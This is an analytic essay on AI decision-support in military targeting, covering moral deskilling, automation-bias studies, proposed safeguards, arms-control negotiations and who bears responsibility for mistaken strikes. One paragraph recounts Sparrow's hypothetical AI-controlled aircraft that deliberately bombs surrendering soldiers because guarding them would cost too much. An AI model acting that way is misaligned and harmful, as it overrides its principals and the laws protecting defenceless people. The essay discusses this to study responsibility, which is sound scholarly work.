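*Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2015) starts from Aristotle's idea that people learn to act well much as they learn a craft, through repeated practice in suitable conditions. Craft skills can disappear when machines take over the practice. For example, a factory that buys automatic lathes will eventually have few workers who can turn a part by hand. Vallor argues that moral skill is vulnerable in the same way, and that soldiers could lose it if machines take over the situations where they now use it. She considers moral skill necessary for virtue but not sufficient, since someone can see what is right and not do it. She doesn't think the loss is inevitable, and the "upskilling" in her title refers to technology that gives people more or better practice.

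A major who questioned target files for ten years before the software arrived may lose some of that skill, while a lieutenant who has only ever worked with the software may never develop it. An army could probably help the major with a refresher course, but it would have to teach the lieutenant from the beginning, and the officers experienced enough to teach him will eventually retire.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply the argument to decision-support systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They add that deferring is also practice, so an officer who accepts recommendations all day trains herself to accept them. Her judgement could weaken even while the software improves her results. They don't want armies to give up the software, and they think an officer who routinely ignores useful tools lacks prudence.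 Their worry is partly practical, because commanders will sometimes have to plan without AI.

Approving targets may not give officers less practice, though. An officer who sees forty files a day meets far more hard cases than one who saw fifty a year, and she might become a better judge. But practice improves her judgement only if she forms her own view and finds out about her mistakes, so the deskilling argument is strongest where reviews are short and nobody tells the reviewers the results.

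Officers also use moral judgement outside the targeting cell, for instance when they discipline a soldier or assign dangerous work. Some of that practice may carry over to targeting, but probably not all of it, because little else in an officer's life resembles weighing the deaths of three civilians against the escape of two commanders.

In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect governments to use AI predictions and recommendations when they decide whether to go to war. They worry that leaders will mistake fluent software for something that seeks the truth and reflects on its advice, and will then be more willing to hand over responsibility. A head of government may face such a decision once or twice in a career, so she can't become skilled at it through practice and depends on advisers who have spent decades assessing threats. Erskine and Miller note that leaders would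 still make the final decision but that software might displace some of their advisers. A leader could then lose access to practised judgement even if her own judgement didn't decline.

### What happened to doctors and pilots

Nobody appears to have measured whether officers' moral judgement declines after years of using targeting software. Ringquist and Thompson describe the systems Israel used in Gaza but do not discuss whether the people who used them lost any skill. The closest evidence comes from professions where it is easier to tell who was right.

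Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel during an examination. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

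A drop of six percentage points in three months is large, but the software may not have caused all of it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the centres carried out many more examinations in the later period, so doctors may have been more tired. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they had got used to the software's help. This distinction matters to an army because it can correct a lapse in attention faster than it can rebuild a skill.

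Pilots offer a closer comparison because they supervise automation for most of a flight. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even those who rarely did. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks.

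The pilots' problems suggest that an officer might keep reading target files fluently while getting worse at noticing that a file has no recent image. But this is only an analogy, and both studies measured tasks with a correct answer. Finding an adenoma or tracking an aircraft does not involve deciding how many deaths a military advantage justifies.

### Training officers to doubt

Ringquist and Thompson want officers to learn staff work both with and without AI, and to learn when to rely mainly on their own judgement. Practising without the software has little downside in peacetime, but in a war it reduces output. Suppose a headquarters handles 320 nominations a day with the software and eight by hand. Working by hand one day in ten would cut its output by about a tenth. A commander short of good targets might accept that, but one trying to strike 1,000 sites in a day would not.

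A US Army brigade taught ethics during its deployment in Iraq, which is some evidence against the claim that armies drop such training once fighting starts. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner and colleagues, 2011) assessed the programme, in which leaders discussed film scenes with their soldiers. The share of surveyed soldiers who reported unnecessary damage to private property fell from 13.6% before the training to 5.0% afterwards, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The soldiers reported on themselves and their units, and the study had no untrained comparison group, so other changes in Iraq may explain part of the improvement.

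Ethics training alone wouldn't teach an officer to catch a wrong recommendation. She probably needs to see the software fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen it make a few wrong diagnoses in training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong. The sample was small, but the method is cheap, and an army could teach from its own record of mistaken target nominations. That material would date quickly if, as Schwarz expects, frequent software updates replace old faults with new ones.

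Experience only partly protects people from following bad AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so they still got most scans wrong when the advice was wrong. An officer usually knows far less about a building in a town she has never visited than these radiologists knew about breast scans.

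### Putting ethics into the software

Other proposals would change the software instead of its users. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson (2025) combines three traditions of moral philosophy in a framework for decision-support systems. Virtue ethics concerns the character of the person who decides. Deontological constraints are duties that hold whatever the results, such as the duty never to attack civilians deliberately. Consequentialist reasoning compares the likely results of each choice. Johnson also adapts exemplarism, the idea that people learn morality from admirable individuals, to military use. He wants designers to build these ideas into the software so that it supports a person's decision without replacing it.

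The major has two minutes to decide whether to strike a command post with three civilians inside. Software of this kind might check the strike against fixed limits, estimate what would follow if the two commanders escaped, and show her how a respected officer handled a similar case. These results could easily conflict. If the software ranked them for her, its designers would have settled the moral question months earlier. If it only listed them, she would have three more results to read in those two minutes. The framework therefore suits planned strikes much better than urgent ones.

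This idea is also in tension with Vallor's argument, because an officer who is given ready-made moral reasoning gets less practice at doing her own. The software might help her more if it asked questions, such as who else uses the building, and left her to find the answers.

Johnson's safeguards include mandatory override mechanisms, trust calibration and training for specific contexts. An officer using decision-support software can already reject any recommendation, so a formal right to override adds little. How easily she can reject one matters more. Making rejection as easy as approval on her screen would take up no one's time.

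*Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2026), a conference paper, proposes tiered overrides, a log of dissent and audit trails. The tiers would presumably send graver cases to more senior people. Armies already do this when they expect many civilian deaths, but waiting for a general's approval can take longer than any other safeguard. In combat, armies may well keep the tiers but raise the threshold for senior approval, as Israel reportedly did in Gaza.

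Software can write audit trails, so keeping them takes almost no time during a strike. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that they can show what information a commander considered and which options she rejected, whereas human decisions under stress have always been opaque. They could also help counter deskilling if someone used them to tell each officer how the strikes she approved turned out.

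The conference paper also suggests measuring how often people override the software. A low rate could mean that the officers are passive or that the software is good, and officers who know they are being measured may reject a few targets for show. A more useful test would plant some wrong nominations among the real ones. Airports test screeners in a similar way by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. If ten planted nominations were added to the 500 an officer handled each week, her work would grow by 2%, and every Friday she would learn how many she had caught. A crew might strike a planted target, so the system would have to withdraw it the moment she approved it. Many commanders would refuse to put false data into a live targeting system, but they could run the same test in exercises.

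Trust calibration means matching people's trust to the software's reliability. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that showing a program's confidence in each answer helped people judge when to trust it. But the decisions people made with the program didn't become more accurate, apparently because they knew little that the program didn't. An officer in the same position would learn which recommendations were doubtful, but she would need another source, such as a drone flight, to resolve the doubt, and that takes time. The confidence figure also has to be accurate, unlike the 90% in the Air Force test.

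### Slowing down the screen

Some designers try to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who chose replacements for high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. Some saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to decide for themselves first, click to see the suggestion, or wait about 30 seconds for it. People in these slower groups followed wrong suggestions less often than those who got an immediate explanation. The reduction was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

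A 30-second delay matters more when a headquarters works faster. If each target gets about 14 minutes of staff time, the delay would take up less than 4% of it. Ringquist and Thompson cite a 2025 American goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour to select or dismiss targets. Twenty people working at that rate would have 72 seconds for each decision, and the delay would take up more than 40% of that time. The delay would also achieve nothing if the officer had no information to examine during it.

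A headquarters under pressure would probably drop a fixed delay before any other safeguard, because the lost seconds are much easier to notice than the mistakes it prevents. The crew of a ship with a missile approaching would be right to switch it off. The delay would be more durable if it applied only to buildings and other fixed targets, for which 30 seconds can hardly matter, and if removing it required a senior officer's signature.

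Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's may add less time than it seems to. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's took no longer. They were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more stubborn, which protects against bad advice but also wastes some good advice. In military decisions, that stubbornness may be better for civilians near a target if it leads officers to reject strikes, and worse if it leads them to insist on strikes that the software advises against.

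The radiologists could read an X-ray before any advice arrived, but an officer usually opens a file because the software has nominated the building. She could judge independently only if the system mixed nominated buildings with others and hid which were which. If it sent her ten files, six of them for nominated buildings, she would read two-thirds more files than if it sent only those six. A headquarters might do this for a sample of its planned targets, but could hardly do it for all of them in the first days of a war.

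Keeping real alternatives on the screen takes less time. In the delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people with at least two usable options felt more responsible than people with one. For the garage, the options might be to strike now, strike at night when the neighbours are away, send another drone or leave the garage alone. Displaying these options takes no time, although sending another drone does. When a rocket launcher is driving off, most of these options are no longer available, and displaying them would serve no purpose.

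People can supply alternatives too. War on the Rocks describes British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Assigning the second question to one adviser means that somebody practises asking it every day. This takes the adviser a few minutes per target, and an understaffed headquarters will be tempted to merge the two roles.

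### Which rules cover advice?

Militaries are less likely to drop a safeguard in wartime if a rule requires it. The Pentagon issued the best-known American rule, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last reissued it in 2023. The directive does not define the appropriate level of human judgement, but as Ringquist and Thompson explain, it is more specific about preparation, and requires regular training, usable interfaces, doctrine and realistic tests.

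The directive governs weapon systems, including those that find possible targets and present them to an operator who selects among them, so it plausibly applies to a crew aid such as ATLAS. It seems not to apply to Maven, which isn't part of any weapon. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 covers decision support, but its main purpose is to spread AI faster. It also instructs officials to include terms permitting "any lawful use" in contracts with AI suppliers.

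The draft that the expert group in Geneva had been discussing left out most decision support, because its definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't cover software that only recommends a target. The December version, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would have barred states from making or acquiring weapons that can't comply with the law of war, except for a minimum number for training and countermeasures. Before the last session, in August 2026, the ICRC (2026) urged governments not to narrow the definition, because all the other provisions depend on it.

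The final report kept a definition and a requirement of human control and judgement, but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Austria's delegate complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia told the same meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. One change to the text moved the word "human", so that "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment". On its own, the new phrase might allow a machine to exercise the control. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according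 to another United Nations transcript.

The Review Conference in November 2026 did not open treaty negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed them, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the block to Russia. The conference instead adopted a two-year mandate asking governments only to "elaborate" a possible accord, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

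Unlike the Geneva talks, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover military AI in general, including decision support. About 60 countries endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at the Seoul summit in 2024. The next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, also produced a non-binding declaration. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, and that the United States and China did not.

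The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, goes furthest in addressing Schwarz's concerns. It explicitly counts decision-support systems as military AI, and its signatories commit to training users to judge the systems' output in context and to reduce automation bias. It too is voluntary, and it doesn't specify how much training is enough or how anyone would check that it worked.

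The most detailed negotiations therefore concern weapons that act alone, while the texts that cover AI advice are vague and voluntary. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing an opportunity to combine the two discussions. They may continue to miss it, partly because governments find it easier to agree on a definition of a weapon than on how a headquarters should organise its work.

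### Anthropic's red line

In February 2026, Anthropic drew a similar line between weapons and advice when it refused to let the US military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons. It also refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons in future. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. It said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Defense Secretary Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

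Despite the refusal, the military reportedly used Claude, as part of Maven, in the strikes on Iran that began the same month. Anthropic's terms permitted this as long as people made the decisions to attack.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Rosa Villar, a researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, objects to what she sees as the assumption behind a ban on unsupervised weapons, that the main safeguard is a human who authorises the attack. People regard a war as legitimate partly because they believe that soldiers take care to spare civilians. Human approval creates the impression of care even if the approver can't assess the target, so the legitimacy may be an illusion.

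Villar sees the problem in software that generates target profiles. For example, a civilian who joins in the fighting loses legal protection only while he is taking part, so an officer can't tell whether he may be attacked tonight without knowing what he is doing tonight. A profile built from his phone and his acquaintances shows that he resembles other fighters, not what he is doing. Villar does not object to software that displays information and leaves the person to decide who may be a lawful target.

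Villar's general conclusion is too strong. She writes that profiles prevent operators from gaining the context they need, but an officer who receives a profile can still send a drone to look or wait a day if superiors allow it. Human analysts also hand over files they have already interpreted. Villar also treats decision support as an attempt to win public acceptance for controversial weapons, but armies have simpler reasons to buy it, such as having too much data and too few analysts.

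A company that supplies AI to armed forces can check fairly easily whether a weapon fires without a person's approval. It can't easily see whether that person had 14 minutes or 20 seconds to decide, or had anything to look at besides the AI's recommendation. Those details determine whether the approval involved any judgement. To find them out, the company would need the headquarters' logs, which armed forces are unlikely to share during a war. A government could demand the logs from its own military, set a minimum time for reviewing fixed targets and require evidence from a second source without waiting for an international agreement in Geneva.

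## Who can fairly be held accountable for decisions made with little deliberation?

Suppose a government demands the logs after a strike on the wrong house and learns from them that the officer who approved it had 20 seconds to decide. If Schwarz is right that software and haste took away what the officer needed to decide as a moral agent, it seems unfair to blame her. Blaming her would be fair only if she could still judge the recommendation, in which case the system did not take away her agency.

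People who think AI targeting destroys moral agency usually want someone held accountable for the deaths, but their argument implies that the person who approved the strike is not to blame. People who think human approval keeps humans in control have the opposite problem, because they have to blame that person for mistakes she had no time to notice.

Those who agree with Schwarz can respond by holding people further up the hierarchy accountable. Whoever decided that the officer should have 20 seconds may have had weeks to think about it, and neither screens nor speed prevented that person from deliberating. Those who disagree can reply that agency comes in degrees, so an officer with four minutes and a recent picture deserves more blame for a mistake than one with 20 seconds and a score. These answers are compatible, and both fit the weaker version of Schwarz's conclusion, that nobody can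 guarantee enough agency.

An army can also hold the officer accountable without blaming her, by making her explain the decision to an inquiry and taking her off duty until she has had better training. But if she is only slightly to blame and everyone above her blames someone else, the family may never learn who was responsible for the deaths.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In the early and influential paper *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He holds that an army treats its enemies like vermin if nobody is responsible for killing them, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why the deaths happened.

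He imagines a future aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI has identified them correctly. Perhaps it calculated that guarding them as prisoners would take too many resources.

Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly be blamed when an autonomous aircraft attacks the wrong targets. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, in which case the buyers accepted the risk. If the aircraft also learns from experience, its programmers are no more responsible for it than parents are for children who have left home. An artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target, but Sparrow thinks a commander is in a different position when the machine really chooses its own targets, because she would be answering for a decision she didn't control. Nobody can punish the machine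 itself, because it can't suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that adults don't fully control them but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. An army could decide to blame the commander, but that would be unfair to her. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who has to answer for them. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons whose nature typically leaves nobody responsible.

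Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons because a person makes the decision. Sparrow says that requiring human approval avoids the problem in the short to medium term, though he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets faster. Today's targeting software is also far from the machine he imagined. A program that mislabels a shed is like a faulty instrument in that it has not decided to kill anyone.

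Still, Sparrow thinks a version of the problem returns when people rely heavily on a computer's output. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons that mark aircraft as friend or foe and show how dangerous they are. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for shooting down a friendly aircraft. Many people could be held responsible, but each has a partial excuse. The pilot relied on the icon, the engineer never chose a target, and the commander wasn't in the cockpit.

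### Is there really a gap?

Several philosophers deny that even autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Leveringhaus thinks the idea of a gap too easily excuses the people who deploy such weapons. They can't know what a weapon will do at a given moment, but they know it may do something unforeseen, and they are responsible for choosing to expose others to that risk, whether the choice is reasonable or reckless.

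The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) similarly argues that politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon's effects were unpredictable are responsible if they deploy it and it does unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators with the same information share the responsibility. Miller cites Uwe Steinhoff, who denied in 2013 that a responsibility gap exists and is among those who hold politicians responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points out that the military hierarchy already divides responsibility between decision-makers at different levels. According to Wood (2024), it will almost always be obvious that one or more people are responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows.

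These replies are convincing about unpredictability, because people can know that a weapon is unpredictable before they use it. But Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate, objects that finding someone to blame is not always enough. Blaming an engineer for a bad design doesn't show who is responsible for an attack, just as a manufacturer's responsibility for a rifle's safety doesn't settle who is responsible for a shot. The objection is somewhat weaker for decision support, because the officer who approves a strike is clearly a user of the system, though the officer may have been unable to judge its advice.

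Others accept that sometimes nobody is to blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Oimann describes, compare autonomous weapons to a bridge. If the bridge collapses because an engineer overlooked ordinary changes in temperature, the engineer is responsible. If a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, and building for such storms would have cost too much, people may die without anyone being at fault. On this view, an army that sets a reasonable standard of reliability and keeps to it can also have accidents for which nobody is to blame.

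The bridge comparison is less reassuring when applied to targeting. People who cross the bridge benefit from its lower cost and may have had some say in the standard, but a family near a target has neither advantage. The errors are also not rare. If one in 20 of a program's nominations is wrong and an army acts on 1,000 of them, about 50 will be mistakes, and the commander can work this out before the first strike. Accepting that number may be justified in some wars, but the commander can't later attribute the mistakes to bad luck.

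Patrick Taylor Smith, another philosopher in Oimann's survey, argues that wars fought by people have similar gaps, since commanders can't anticipate everything their soldiers will do. This is true, but a soldier who shoots a prisoner can usually stand trial.

Leveringhaus adds that the state can be held responsible for a death even if no individual can. The United States compensated the families of Afghan civilians killed by Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, although he had left his base without permission and acted outside the chain of command. Compensation matters to families, but it doesn't tell them who was responsible, and Sparrow thinks they are owed that answer.

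### When the nearest person takes the blame

Having too many possible culprits can be as harmful as having none. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage, and found that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary of Elish's idea by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

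*This morning’s Observer column* applies the term "crumple zone" to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car. The Uber case shows that people in a crumple zone are not always innocent. The car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. But the people who put an unreliable car on a public road with one bored person to watch it had also done something wrong.

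An officer who approves AI recommendations risks becoming a crumple zone, because her name is on the approval and the manufacturer can say that its software only advises. She may also be afraid to reject advice. *Humanity in War?*, an article on human control and criminal law, points out that operators know they will have to justify themselves if they reject a recommendation that later proves correct. If she has to defend every rejection while approvals usually pass without comment, she will tend to approve, and the blame for a bad strike will fall on her.

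Filler describes a "moral car wash" in which senior leaders can claim that they lacked knowledge, control or evidence, leaving their subordinates to bear most of the accountability. He doesn't think AI makes this inevitable, and he attributes any gap in accountability to an institution's deliberate or negligent choices.

### Blame for setting the pace

A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink, and by the same reasoning, whoever set an officer's workload can be responsible for her mistake. If eight reviewers at a headquarters each work ten hours a day and a proper check of a building, including recent drone video, takes 40 minutes, they can check 120 buildings a day between them. If their brigadier orders them to process 400, at least 280 will go through without a proper check, however conscientious the reviewers are, and the brigadier can see this without any knowledge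 of AI.

The brigadier may be able to defend his choice if the enemy is about to fire rockets from the targeted buildings, but he could hardly defend it if the buildings will still be there next week. If a minister demanded 400 targets a day, the minister shares the blame, but the brigadier could have objected or asked for more reviewers.

The brigadier also isn't responsible for every later mistake. If a reviewer approves a strike on a house because she has a grudge against its owner, the quota doesn't explain her decision. But the quota does explain why nobody noticed that a file was out of date, and he could have foreseen mistakes of that kind.

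Another brigadier might set the same quota and, by luck, no family would die. His decision would be just as bad, but there would probably be no inquiry. Armies that investigate who set the pace only after a disaster therefore miss most of the people who deserve criticism.

### A mistaken strike

At 2:15 one morning, a captain at this headquarters opens the file on a building in the port that the software has flagged as a weapons store. Four minutes later she approves a strike, which kills nine people on the night shift of a fish-packing plant.

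An inquiry finds mistakes at every stage. The company that made the software knew from its own tests that the program often mistakes fish crates for rocket boxes, but it told the defence ministry only that the program was right 90% of the time. A procurement official skipped a required trial in coastal towns because the army wanted the software by spring. The reviewers had warned the brigadier in writing that they couldn't keep up with the quota, but he didn't change it. The captain didn't open a picture in her file that showed workers carrying fish through the door the previous evening.

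The captain deserves some blame, because looking at the picture would have taken her a minute. But the quota left an average of 12 minutes for each file, and nobody had told her about the fish crates. She would deserve much more blame if she had ignored a warning about them, and almost none if the file had contained no picture. In any case, she should have to explain her decision, because investigators need to know why she didn't look.

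The brigadier is more to blame than the captain. He knew that most buildings weren't getting a proper check, he had time to think about it, and the plant would still be there later. He didn't know about the crates either, but a proper check would probably have revealed them.

The official didn't know about the fault, but only because she had skipped the trial that was meant to find such faults. Her responsibility depends partly on how strong her reasons for skipping it were. A spring deadline is a poor reason unless the army urgently needed the software. The company's managers knew about the fault, unlike the official and the brigadier. By leaving out the port results, they made it harder for everyone after them to judge well, and they are probably as much to blame as the brigadier. A junior engineer who labelled training pictures and never saw the test results is not as much to blame.

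As Oimann notes, there is no fixed amount of responsibility to share out, so one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others are also at fault. The brigadier can truthfully say that the strike wouldn't have happened if the company had been honest, but that doesn't excuse his quota.

If the company had reported the port results clearly, much of its responsibility would pass to whoever chose to use the program there anyway. If the trial had taken place, the quota had been 120, and the captain had carefully studied a misleading picture, perhaps nobody would be to blame, though the state should still compensate the families.

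### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Few of these people would be criminally liable. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally or to launch an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Prosecutors generally must prove both intent and knowledge. The captain meant to destroy the building but believed it held weapons, and an honest mistake of that kind normally defeats the charge even if she was careless.

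*Humanity in War?* raises the concern that the law may be too hard on operators. It finds that under the Rome Statute and Germany's code of international crimes, an operator can meet the requirements of causation and intent even though her ability to decide was severely limited, because neither requirement takes account of a lack of time or the difficulty of contradicting a machine. The concern is reasonable for an officer who sees civilians on the screen and approves the strike in a rush. It seems exaggerated for an officer misled by the software, because she doesn't know that she is attacking civilians.

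The article proposes that courts should also require effective human control before they hold an operator criminally responsible. This would protect rushed officers, but an army could then avoid prosecutions by giving its operators as little control as possible, unless the people who designed their work could be prosecuted.

Command responsibility is unlikely to reach them, because it requires a crime by a subordinate and the captain probably committed none. Under this rule, a commander is criminally liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or punish them. It is much easier to prove that a commander should have known about a crime than to prove intent. *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps* (2023) considers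 whether a commander can have effective control over a non-human subordinate. Even if he can, software has no intent and so can't commit the required crime.

Prosecutors could try to charge the brigadier for his own decision. Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a result if he knows that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. If the program is wrong about 10% of the 400 buildings and the reviewers approve nearly all of them, he can be practically certain that some strikes will hit civilian buildings. But any particular strike will probably hit a military target, and he doesn't know which ones won't. It is unclear whether this knowledge is enough to establish intent, and no international court seems to have ruled on such a case.

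Recklessness, which the United Nations mission found in the strike on the school in Minab, would fit the brigadier better. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute's general rule seems to require more. The mission's finding might therefore not support a conviction at the International Criminal Court.

Lawyers judge whether an attack was proportionate by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided. In its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić, whose forces had besieged Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The test depends on what the attacker could have known beforehand rather than on the number of people killed.

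Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, argues that AI decision support puts this standard under pressure because it affects both the information commanders have and the judgement they are supposed to exercise. Suppose the software estimates that a strike will kill two civilians, but the strike kills 30. If most commanders rely on such estimates, the standard's wording would allow a court to find that doing so was reasonable, which would mean common practice had lowered the standard. It would also allow a stricter court to hold that a reasonable commander finds out how often the estimates are wrong in similar places, or looks for a second source.

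The duty to take precautions extends beyond the captain. As Villar notes, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. The brigadier could argue that more checking wasn't feasible with eight reviewers and 400 buildings, but he set the quota himself. If a commander can make checks unfeasible by ordering more strikes, the duty loses much of its force.

Armed forces can discipline a commander without proving a crime. Filler explains that under US Navy Regulations, a ship's captain remains responsible for a collision that happens while she is asleep, and that the navy removes commanders who have failed to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision. An army could relieve the brigadier on the same grounds the week after the strike, whatever a court might decide years later.

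### Does a log show deliberation?

Audit trails might make it easier to hold people accountable after a strike. Dan Saxon, a legal scholar whom Oimann cites, thinks recordings made by autonomous drones may eventually help establish individual criminal responsibility. Filler agrees that such records help, but he distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability.

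Oimann objects that tracing every cause of an attack still doesn't settle who is morally responsible. This is true of autonomous weapons, where nobody may have controlled the outcome. With decision support, though, much depends on what the officer knew, which a log can help establish. In the port case, the log would show that the captain had a picture of the building and never opened it. It could also clear her if the software had left the picture out.

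Logs can show that an officer didn't deliberate, because nobody can weigh a picture she never saw or read a ten-page file in 20 seconds, but they can't show that she did. If the captain had opened the picture at 2:15 and approved the strike at 2:18, she might have studied it for three minutes, or answered the telephone and then clicked. A short interval doesn't always mean too little thought, since an officer who has watched a building for three days may need only 20 seconds to decide.

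Software could require officers to type their reasons, which would help if they wrote something specific, such as "two lorries unloaded long crates on Tuesday". Officers with a quota of 400 files would more likely paste the same sentence into each one, though an inspector could at least notice the repetition.

Patterns across many decisions are more informative than a single entry. If an officer spends longer on buildings in the port after a warning about fish crates, and rejects more of them, she is responding to reasons. If she still approves 99% of the nominations everywhere, in about the same time, she probably isn't. To see this, investigators would need hundreds of entries and a comparison with colleagues who had the same workload.

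Logs also record some people much more closely than others. The headquarters' system records the captain's actions to the second, but the brigadier may have set the quota in a conversation, the official may have cancelled the trial by telephone, and the company keeps its test results on its own computers. An inquiry that starts from the log will learn most about the captain, which makes her even easier to blame. An army that wants logs to improve accountability should also record who set the quota, how many reviewers were on duty, what warnings they sent and who decided to use the software in the port.

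## Does lost deliberation matter if fewer civilians die?

Better records would help the families of the people killed at the fish-packing plant find out who was responsible, but the families would surely have preferred that the army hadn't hit the plant. If AI makes fewer mistakes than soldiers, rejecting it because soldiers would have deliberated more may seem wrong.

### Machines without fear or anger

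The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the late 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he starts from how soldiers behave. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians, such as by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Some of this behaviour comes from fear and anger, which machines don't feel.

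A machine also doesn't have to protect itself. It could hold its fire until its sensors confirmed that a man was carrying a rifle, even if it risked being destroyed, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. People under stress can also fit new facts into a story they already believe, as the crew of the Vincennes seems to have done, and Arkin thinks machines could avoid this mistake. His design includes an "ethical governor" that checks each proposed attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and blocks any that breaks them.

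The argument that machines may kill fewer civilians because they feel no fear or anger is weaker for decision-support systems, because soldiers still make the decisions. The officer who approves a strike may be afraid, and the general who decides how many civilian deaths are acceptable may be furious. If the general's anger leads to a loose limit, the software will apply it as consistently as a strict one.

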